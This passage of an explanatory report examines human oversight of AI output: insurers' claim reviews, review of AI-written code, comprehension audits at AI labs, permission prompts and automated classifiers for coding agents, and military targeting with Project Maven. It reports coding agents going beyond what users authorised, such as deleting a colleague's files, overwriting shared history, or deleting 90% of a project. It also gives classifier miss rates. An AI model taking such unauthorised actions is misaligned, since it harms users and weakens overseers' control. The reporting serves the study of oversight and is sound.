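The California rule in the Cigna case specifies who may deny care, but not how long that person must spend on the review or what they must examine. Other state rules set general standards for the review. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying.

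Newer laws are more specific. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its tool isn't AI. Arizona's House Bill 2175, also from 2025, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

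These laws set standards for how a doctor examines a case, and California's would be hard to meet without seeing some of the patient's history. But none of them sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A minimum time would be clumsy, since a doctor may need seconds to spot a typing error in a code and an hour to assess spinal surgery. A caseload limit would be easier to enforce. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly count of the PxDx cases they had handled, and a regulator who saw 121,000 denials under one name could tell that the reviews were too short without timing them.

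State insurance laws also leave out many patients. They generally do not apply to plans that employers fund themselves, or to traditional Medicare.

### Appeals as a second check

Patients can appeal a wrong denial, first to the insurer and often then to an independent reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, did both after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had shown a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

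Few people appeal a denial over a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Rogin, on PBS News Hour, cites federal data showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, roughly 100,000.

Because so few patients appeal, an insurer loses little money by wrongly denying claims. If 5% of the patients denied coverage for the nervous-system test appealed, and all of them won, the insurer would still keep about $2.3 million of the expected $2.4 million saving. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny everything and see which claims come back.

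Appeals are also a poor measure of how many denials are wrong. The appeal rate can be low even when patients disagree with the decisions, because many pay the bill to avoid the trouble. Those who do appeal are not a random sample, so a high reversal rate does not show that most denials are wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal and 30 of them win, a reversal rate of 60%. If wrongly and rightly denied patients are equally likely to appeal, about 600 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. But patients with a strong case may be much more likely to appeal. If 30% of the wrongly denied patients appealed, only 100 denials were wrong, and the insurer's appeal statistics would be the same.

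This example also assumes that every appeal reaches the right answer, which van Terheyden's first one did not. A successful appeal does not always mean the first reviewer was careless. Cigna says its medical directors overturn denials when they receive new information showing that a test was necessary. In those cases the original decision may have been reasonable given the information the doctor could see, although the insurer had chosen how much to show. To estimate the true error rate, someone would have to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, with the full medical records.

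## Human review of AI-written code

Programmers who review AI-written code have more to check than they can get through. If the disputed figures are right, Cigna's medical directors responded to a similar overload by barely looking at claims, but two Harvard economists who studied 655 companies found that code reviewers mostly let the queue grow. Reviews took longer, each change received more comments, and the number of reported bugs did not change significantly.

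### What a reviewer does

Programmers write software as text, called source code, and many may work on the same program at once. Each changes a separate copy and saves the changes in small bundles called commits. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, requests corrections and eventually approves the changes. The team then merges them into the main version, which it periodically packages as a release for users. Much of this happens on GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns.

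The code in a pull request may be flawless on its own and still conflict with code elsewhere, so the reviewer needs to know the rest of the codebase too.

Reviewers used to keep up with programmers because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a happy accident that meant nobody had to plan for review. Suppose eight junior programmers each finish one change a day, and a senior colleague needs an hour to review each change. The reviews fill the senior's eight-hour day. If AI lets each junior finish four changes a day, the senior needs 32 hours to review one day's work.

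### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI becomes finished software. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers' work between 2022 and 2026 with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools.

One classification divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit whole files while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and submit a finished pull request.

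Developers may be unusually busy when they start using AI, and those who appear not to use it may be using it privately. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They matched the pairs on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked that the two groups had followed the same trend before adoption. As a placebo test, they repeated the comparison with coding tools that don't use AI.

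The study by Demirer and colleagues is careful, but it isn't an experiment. Someone may start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, in which case the project would explain some of the extra code. Earlier field experiments with autocomplete found a productivity gain of about 26%, whereas Demirer and colleagues found a 36% rise in commits, so their method may overstate the effects somewhat.

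The table gives the output of developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of their estimated output without AI.

| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The steepest drop, from lines to commits, happens before any colleague sees the code, so slow reviewers can't explain it. AI may write long-winded code, or developers may put more into each commit, but either way reviewers have more to read. Developers open 2.5 times as many pull requests, and by a rough calculation each contains about seven times as many lines.

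The multiple falls from 2.5 to 1.3 between the pull request and the release, the stage when code is reviewed and merged. Part of that fall is due to how the researchers counted. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that they did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because these agents cannot release software themselves. The 30% increase in releases therefore reflects only the two older kinds of tool, which raised releases by 10% and 20%. A count of releases also ignores how much new software each one contains.

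Review and difficulty finding users can both hold software back after it is written. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app and software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, although the increase varied and one marketplace changed little. Use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to reach even a modest audience, a problem that faster code review would not solve.

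### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25.

An elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for taxis and taxi drivers if every taxi needs exactly one driver, and very high for two brands of petrol. For code and human effort it is 0.25, much closer to the value for taxis and drivers. If reviewers' time became 10% more expensive relative to code, a company would increase the amount of code per hour of review by only about 2.5%.

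In the model, if the amount of code reaching a stage suddenly grows by a factor of A and human effort there stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of (θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises for each extra 1% of code. The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25.

If θ = 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the stage's output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%, because output would then depend only on human effort. With an elasticity of 1, a tenfold increase in code would raise output by 216%.

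This calculation holds human effort fixed at every later stage, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a big simplification. Companies can ask people to write less code and review more. The model also assumes that AI output needing review is useless until someone reviews it. It therefore excludes careless approval as a way to get more done, although a real company may well try that.

### How companies handled the extra code

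Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish's data include GitHub activity, calendar events and the progress of tasks in Jira, a program many software teams use to organise their work.

Companies started using AI coding agents at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and small trials take longer at some firms than at others. The economists compared early adopters with firms that adopted late or not at all. This comparison works if the firms would have developed similarly without the agents.

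The paper's November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. The table shows its main results for coding agents, as Woodruff (2026) reports them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed in Jira | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
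| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Duration of the review once started | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on writing code (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on reviewing code (estimate) | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Overload does not always lead to rubber-stamping, which would have made reviews quicker and comments rarer. These firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it. The figures imply that they spent about 6% more review labour on each pull request than before, and about the same on each line of code. Woodruff, who writes about software, had argued two days earlier that most teams under this pressure end up rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

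Some of the figures are weaker evidence of careful review than they seem. A change can wait longer for approval because the queue is longer, and review time may include hours spent waiting for the author to reply. AI tools may also have written some of the extra comments, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted automated reviewers. People still wrote most of the comments, but if the tools wrote a quarter of them, human comments per change rose by only about 4%.

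In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton report that a larger share of code changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. That increase would be hard to explain if reviewers were simply approving everything.

The bug reports are encouraging too, because developers were writing 44% more code. If reports per developer stayed level, reports per line fell by about 31%. Reviewers may have caught the additional mistakes, but much of the extra code may have done little, or its bugs may not have been found yet.

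Woodruff also cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and that bug reports are a poor proxy for serious failures because a misaligned button and a day-long outage may each produce one report. The paper has no data on outages, but in one of the economists' 21 interviews, an engineer described outages that AI-generated code had caused. That company now requires a senior engineer to approve such code.

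The estimates have also changed a lot. In August, using data up to March 2026 from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found 23% more pull requests and ruled out an increase in completed work of more than 12%. Three months later, their best estimate of the increase in completed tasks was 13.7%. Better agents or the different set of firms could explain the change. The gain in completed work is therefore uncertain, although in both versions it is well below the gain in code.

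Osmani reports worse results from another large dataset. The software company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Median review time rose by 441.5% and merges without any review by 31.3%. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and teams with disciplined habits did no better than the rest. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market.

The figure for unreviewed merges is also hard to interpret without knowing how common they were before. If it is a count rather than a share of all merges, it may only reflect that developers were merging more overall. The rise in incidents is more worrying, because incidents are closer than bug reports to the harm that review should prevent. Together, the two datasets suggest that some changes now get a slower and more thorough review while others get none.

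Reviews may also be becoming less thorough for reasons unrelated to agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which is consistent with complacency, but the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development are responsible. Those changes could include AI, because developers in the second group may have used it without leaving a visible trace. Demirer and colleagues chose their comparison group from a year earlier to avoid this problem.

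Managers could also take Chen and Stratton's results as a reason to cut review. In their model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff points out that a company can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by approving them automatically, and the two look the same on a manager's dashboard until something breaks.

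### Why companies can't easily add reviewers

Programmers hired to shorten a long review queue don't know the company's code when they start. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its system.

A company might employ 60 programmers, of whom three know the software that handles payments. If agents double the number of changes to that software, those three have twice as many to review, and the other 57 can do little to help. They can spot an obvious mistake in the new code, but they won't know that the monthly accounts depend on the old way of rounding, or that the payments team tried the same shortcut two years ago and had to undo it.

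The 82.8% figure reflects who reviews code now, but it doesn't prove that nobody else could. Companies give the job to people who know the code when they can, and a new employee can learn it. But learning it takes longer than buying a subscription to a coding agent, which a firm can do in an afternoon.

AI-written code also takes more work to review because the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of each change. Osmani explains that agents reason about their work, but developers usually discard that reasoning once the code is finished. One developer Osmani quotes felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Saving a short record of what the agent was trying to do and what it ruled out would remove some of this work.

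Fewer people may also know the code, since programmers at the firms in the Harvard study now spend less time writing it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without AI, and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it. On average, they did not save a significant amount of time either. The result may not apply to experts, because the participants were learning something new.

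### When strangers send the code

A company can tell its own programmers to slow down, but open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, receive pull requests from strangers. The maintainers, who decide what to accept, are in much the same position as journals and courts that have to deal with whatever other people's AI produces.

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes how AI pull requests affected Apache DataFusion, an open-source data-querying program that Lamb helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. If each review took half an hour, one person would need more than six weeks of full-time work to review all 500. The number of people sending their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October.

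Lamb used to believe that anyone who sent a pull request deserved a review. Newcomers had to learn the program, its programming language and the project's procedures before they could contribute, so a pull request was good evidence that they cared. AI agents have weakened that evidence. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts have sent more than 500 to various projects. Lamb thinks most of these people mean well. A prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" sounds helpful, and the person who types it never sees the hours a maintainer spends reviewing the results.

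DataFusion changed its rules in response. Contributors who can't change the main version themselves may now have only three pull requests open at once, so they must choose which matter most. The project turns away fully autonomous agents, and maintainers more readily close pull requests whose authors ignore comments or paste in unedited AI replies. Contributors must also run the automatic tests on their own GitHub allowance. The project used to run them for everyone, and on some autumn days a test waited more than seven hours to start.

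Lamb also asks for changes much more often. One pull request began with more than 1,200 changed lines. After several rounds of requests, the maintainers accepted a version with 191, in which it was clear what the code did. The extra rounds took time, but the project now has about a thousand fewer lines to maintain.

The new rules have not shortened the queue. On 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that this was unlikely to change. A limit of three per account can stop one person from sending dozens, but it does little about a growing number of people who send one or two each. The limit may still help the maintainers spend their time on better work, even if the queue keeps growing.

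Rubber-stamping has also appeared in this project. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve changes apparently just because an AI agent has approved them, and that code quality suffers. This is one maintainer's observation, without figures. Maintainers have fewer ways to respond than the companies in the Harvard study, because they can't move outside contributors from writing code to reviewing it, and many of those contributors wouldn't know the program well enough to review it.

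Other projects leave pull requests unanswered. Osmani cites a 2026 paper in which reviewers had abandoned 38% of the rejected agent-written pull requests. This keeps unread code out of the program, but good fixes can be lost along with bad ones.

### Code that builds the next AI models

AI companies also use agents to write the code that trains and tests new models. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A mistake in this code can affect the model it helps to train, and the company may never notice. If it does, correcting the mistake may require training the model again, which is expensive.

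Anthropic has predicted that if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models generate it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". This prediction assumes that people will keep reviewing code properly. Osmani reports that an automated reviewer raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before that, most had received little more than a glance, which may have been enough for many of the small ones. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

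Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Anthropic, which uses a different measure, reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

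The two figures can't be compared directly, and neither measures whether anyone understood the code. A programmer can steer an agent by telling it that the program still crashes, without reading any of its code.

Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. At the companies in the Harvard study, by contrast, comments per change rose. Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, because wordy code can lower the rate even if reviewers are as careful as before.

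Since no company can expect its staff to read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand a sample of the work they have approved. Independent auditors with access to the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice, so they have little time to cram.

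The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last up to 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse the work or compose answers. No one member has to know everything, as long as someone can answer questions on each important point. The team doesn't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully explain that.

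A team fails if it has a serious gap in its understanding. The company must then pause any release that depends on the team's work, including internal releases, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release and have to withdraw earlier releases that the failures affected. The company should not punish individual employees, because the aim is to find out what people don't understand, and they would hide it if admitting it could damage their careers.

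Auditing a sample takes far less time than reviewing every line. If a team would fail an audit on a share f of its work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding one. The audit meetings would take about 25 hours, plus the auditors' preparation. At a failure rate of 5%, the same 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and a company would need 90 to reach 99%. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing work that looks neglected.

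If one of 17 audits fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 30%. The audits also test understanding, and people who understand their work can still miss mistakes, as did the experienced radiologists who knew how to read a mammogram but followed a wrong suggestion. People may check their work more carefully if they expect to explain it to an examiner, as those who had to account for their decisions did in the flight simulator, but nobody has yet tested whether comprehension audits have this effect.

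They would also slow the companies down on purpose. If a team may release only work that its members can explain, it can't release more than they have time to understand, however much code its agents write. If a company fears that its competitors will refuse this limit, it has a reason to refuse too, unless a regulator imposes the limit on all of them.

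## Approving the actions of coding agents

Reviewing finished code cannot prevent damage that an AI agent does while writing it. An agent that deletes a customer database while looking for a bug may still submit a good fix, and the submitted code will not show the deletion. Many coding tools therefore prompt a person to approve certain actions before the agent takes them.

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, for example by editing files or running programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A developer sets a task, and the model proposes a first action, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The software around the model either carries out the command or stops and shows the developer a permission prompt. If the developer approves, the command runs and its result goes back to the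 model, which proposes the next action. If the developer refuses, the agent has to try something else or give up. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

### Why longer tasks bring more prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), people could not start a large task and walk away because the agent would soon stop and wait for them.

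Other products ask less often because the agent works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it needs no permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from OpenAI's internal use of its agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. At 30 seconds per prompt, checking them would take six hours.

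Agents also work for longer than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some companies now run agents overnight. If an agent takes ten times as many steps and the same share of them needs approval, the developer gets ten times as many approval prompts. One developer complained to researchers that agents lose their speed advantage "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

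Many people respond by turning the prompts off. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. An interruption may also come after a harmful command has run.

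### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 970 of 1,000 proposed commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 970, and so does someone who refuses 30 at random. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examines every request it receives, approved 713 of the 720 requests (99%) in the sample from Codex. To know whether people are reading the prompts, one has to know how many of the commands they should have refused.

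Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't approve everything. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language and appears once instead of dozens of times. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most permission prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can start a long script that the prompt doesn't show.

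But the contrast is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, since plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do. People can reject a safe plan because they prefer another solution, but they seldom care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment where it knew which command people should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked with the agent in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

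Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The totals Anthropic published are enough to calculate the full comparison.

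| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because the testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

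People also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, similar to the vigilance decrement in radar operators. Some of the decline may have another cause, since testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because people approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

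The testers had little reason to be careful, since they were not working on their own projects and a file deleted in a test environment harms nobody. A developer would probably look harder if their own company's database were at stake, so 13.6% may be well below the catch rate in ordinary work. However, people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article announcing that it would move users away from manual prompts. The headline comparison leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the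 dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped deliberate attacks.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. Using real projects avoids the problem of indifferent testers, but users chose their own approval mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each, and an AI model graded the harm.

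### Handing the approvals to a classifier

Anthropic introduced automated approval, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, while large companies could still choose. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files and edit those inside the project without a check by the classifier, because developers can inspect and undo the edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action was justified, whereas people who review AI text have no such protection from a fluent argument.

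The classifier's quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders those actions. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

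Reducing false alarms also increased misses. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first check alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions themselves, so people can sometimes catch what the classifier misses.

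In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history.

OpenAI's automated reviewer works on a similar principle and removes nearly all the prompts. In the Codex sample, the reviewer refused seven times. The agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person would have answered three prompts instead of 720.

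Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to infrastructure, such as the systems that run a live service. An experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands casts doubt on this advice. The advice makes sense if an engineer who approves three changes a week to a familiar system is much more careful than a paid tester answering dozens of prompts. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

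### When the user never stated the limits

An independent test found much higher miss rates than Anthropic's own. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks each, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and made the requests deliberately ambiguous. The agents' automated checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Claude Code's checker had the lowest rate, approving 13 of 24 such actions.

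In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too. The checker approved the deletion because nobody had told it that the agent could delete only the user's files. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files or jobs the agent could touch. For the same recorded actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts. Stronger checking models had brought no consistent improvement.

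The test concentrated on ambiguous requests, and the added sentences were always complete and correct, so these figures don't measure how often the checkers fail in normal use. They do show what a person can add to the decision, because the user knows whose files they meant even if they forgot to say so. The user can apply that knowledge only if they read the approval prompt and the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

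### How developers say they decide

Surveys suggest that many developers don't read permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to change or delete things or to gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers also did this, it didn't help them much, although people's reports of their own care are not very reliable.

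Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully may not review its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

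Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts.

Developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's advice. The sample was not representative, and some of these developers may have other safeguards that make an approval prompt less important. Still, high stakes alone do not seem to make developers read the prompts closely.

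In the survey, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that having something concrete to check may help, though these developers may simply be more careful.

### Rules written in advance

Users can write rules about what an agent may do instead of answering each approval prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

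One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for the person to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
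|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI screened actions first | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, and the time they saved compared with the first group could be due to chance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved the action. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

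Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private data. It would have been the better choice because the assistant didn't need to read any, but people could not know that in advance, and a "never" rule can also block useful work. The experiment doesn't show why people who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, although they reported no more control than the other groups. The simulation also had no real consequences, and its four categories may have been too broad for firm rules.

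The first group's 60% is far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's professional testers, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, whereas people in Anthropic's study had to spot a single dangerous command among many routine ones. In Yan's second group, AI screening raised the share of prompts that deserved refusal to 70%, yet people refused no more of those prompts than the first group did. Sending people only the suspicious cases may therefore improve their attention less than hoped.

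Developers do write firmer rules, but these are often too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost anything the agent might run. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who turned off another agent's deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

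The sentences that Yang and colleagues added worked better because each applied to a single task and specified what the agent could touch. Writing such a sentence takes effort and requires the user to foresee the problem. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules after a user gives the same approval several times, such as always allowing messages to one person. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference. For example, a system that learned from the clicks of Anthropic's testers would treat dangerous commands as something people want to allow.

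## Human approval of AI-selected military targets

The United States military turned to AI because its analysts could not watch all the video its drones recorded. It now also uses AI to help choose what to bomb. People in the chain of command still approve strikes, but the public knows very little about how closely they look at each target.

### From labelling video to planning strikes

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a team to run what became Project Maven. The U.S. Department of Defense said it would help a workforce overwhelmed by data, including millions of hours of video. The project's first director, Jack Shanahan, complained that analysts spent 80% of their time on "mundane, administrative tasks". An analyst who spotted something in a video usually typed it into a spreadsheet, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets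 Its First Mission* (2017). The team began by teaching software to recognise 38 classes of objects.

Some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Maxar, a commercial satellite company, as an example of the problem. In 2022 Maxar's chief technology officer estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

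Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike on the same screen. The system also uses Anthropic's language model Claude, which can summarise documents. Senior officials said that in the 2026 war against Iran, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

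### What people are supposed to check

People check different things at different stages. The table combines CSIS's description with two other accounts. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how the Army developed the system. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how planned targets are handled, relying on former officials and unnamed people familiar with the bombing campaign.

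| Stage | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|
| An AI model labels an object in an image | Is the label right? |
| A site goes on the target list | Is it a lawful military target? |
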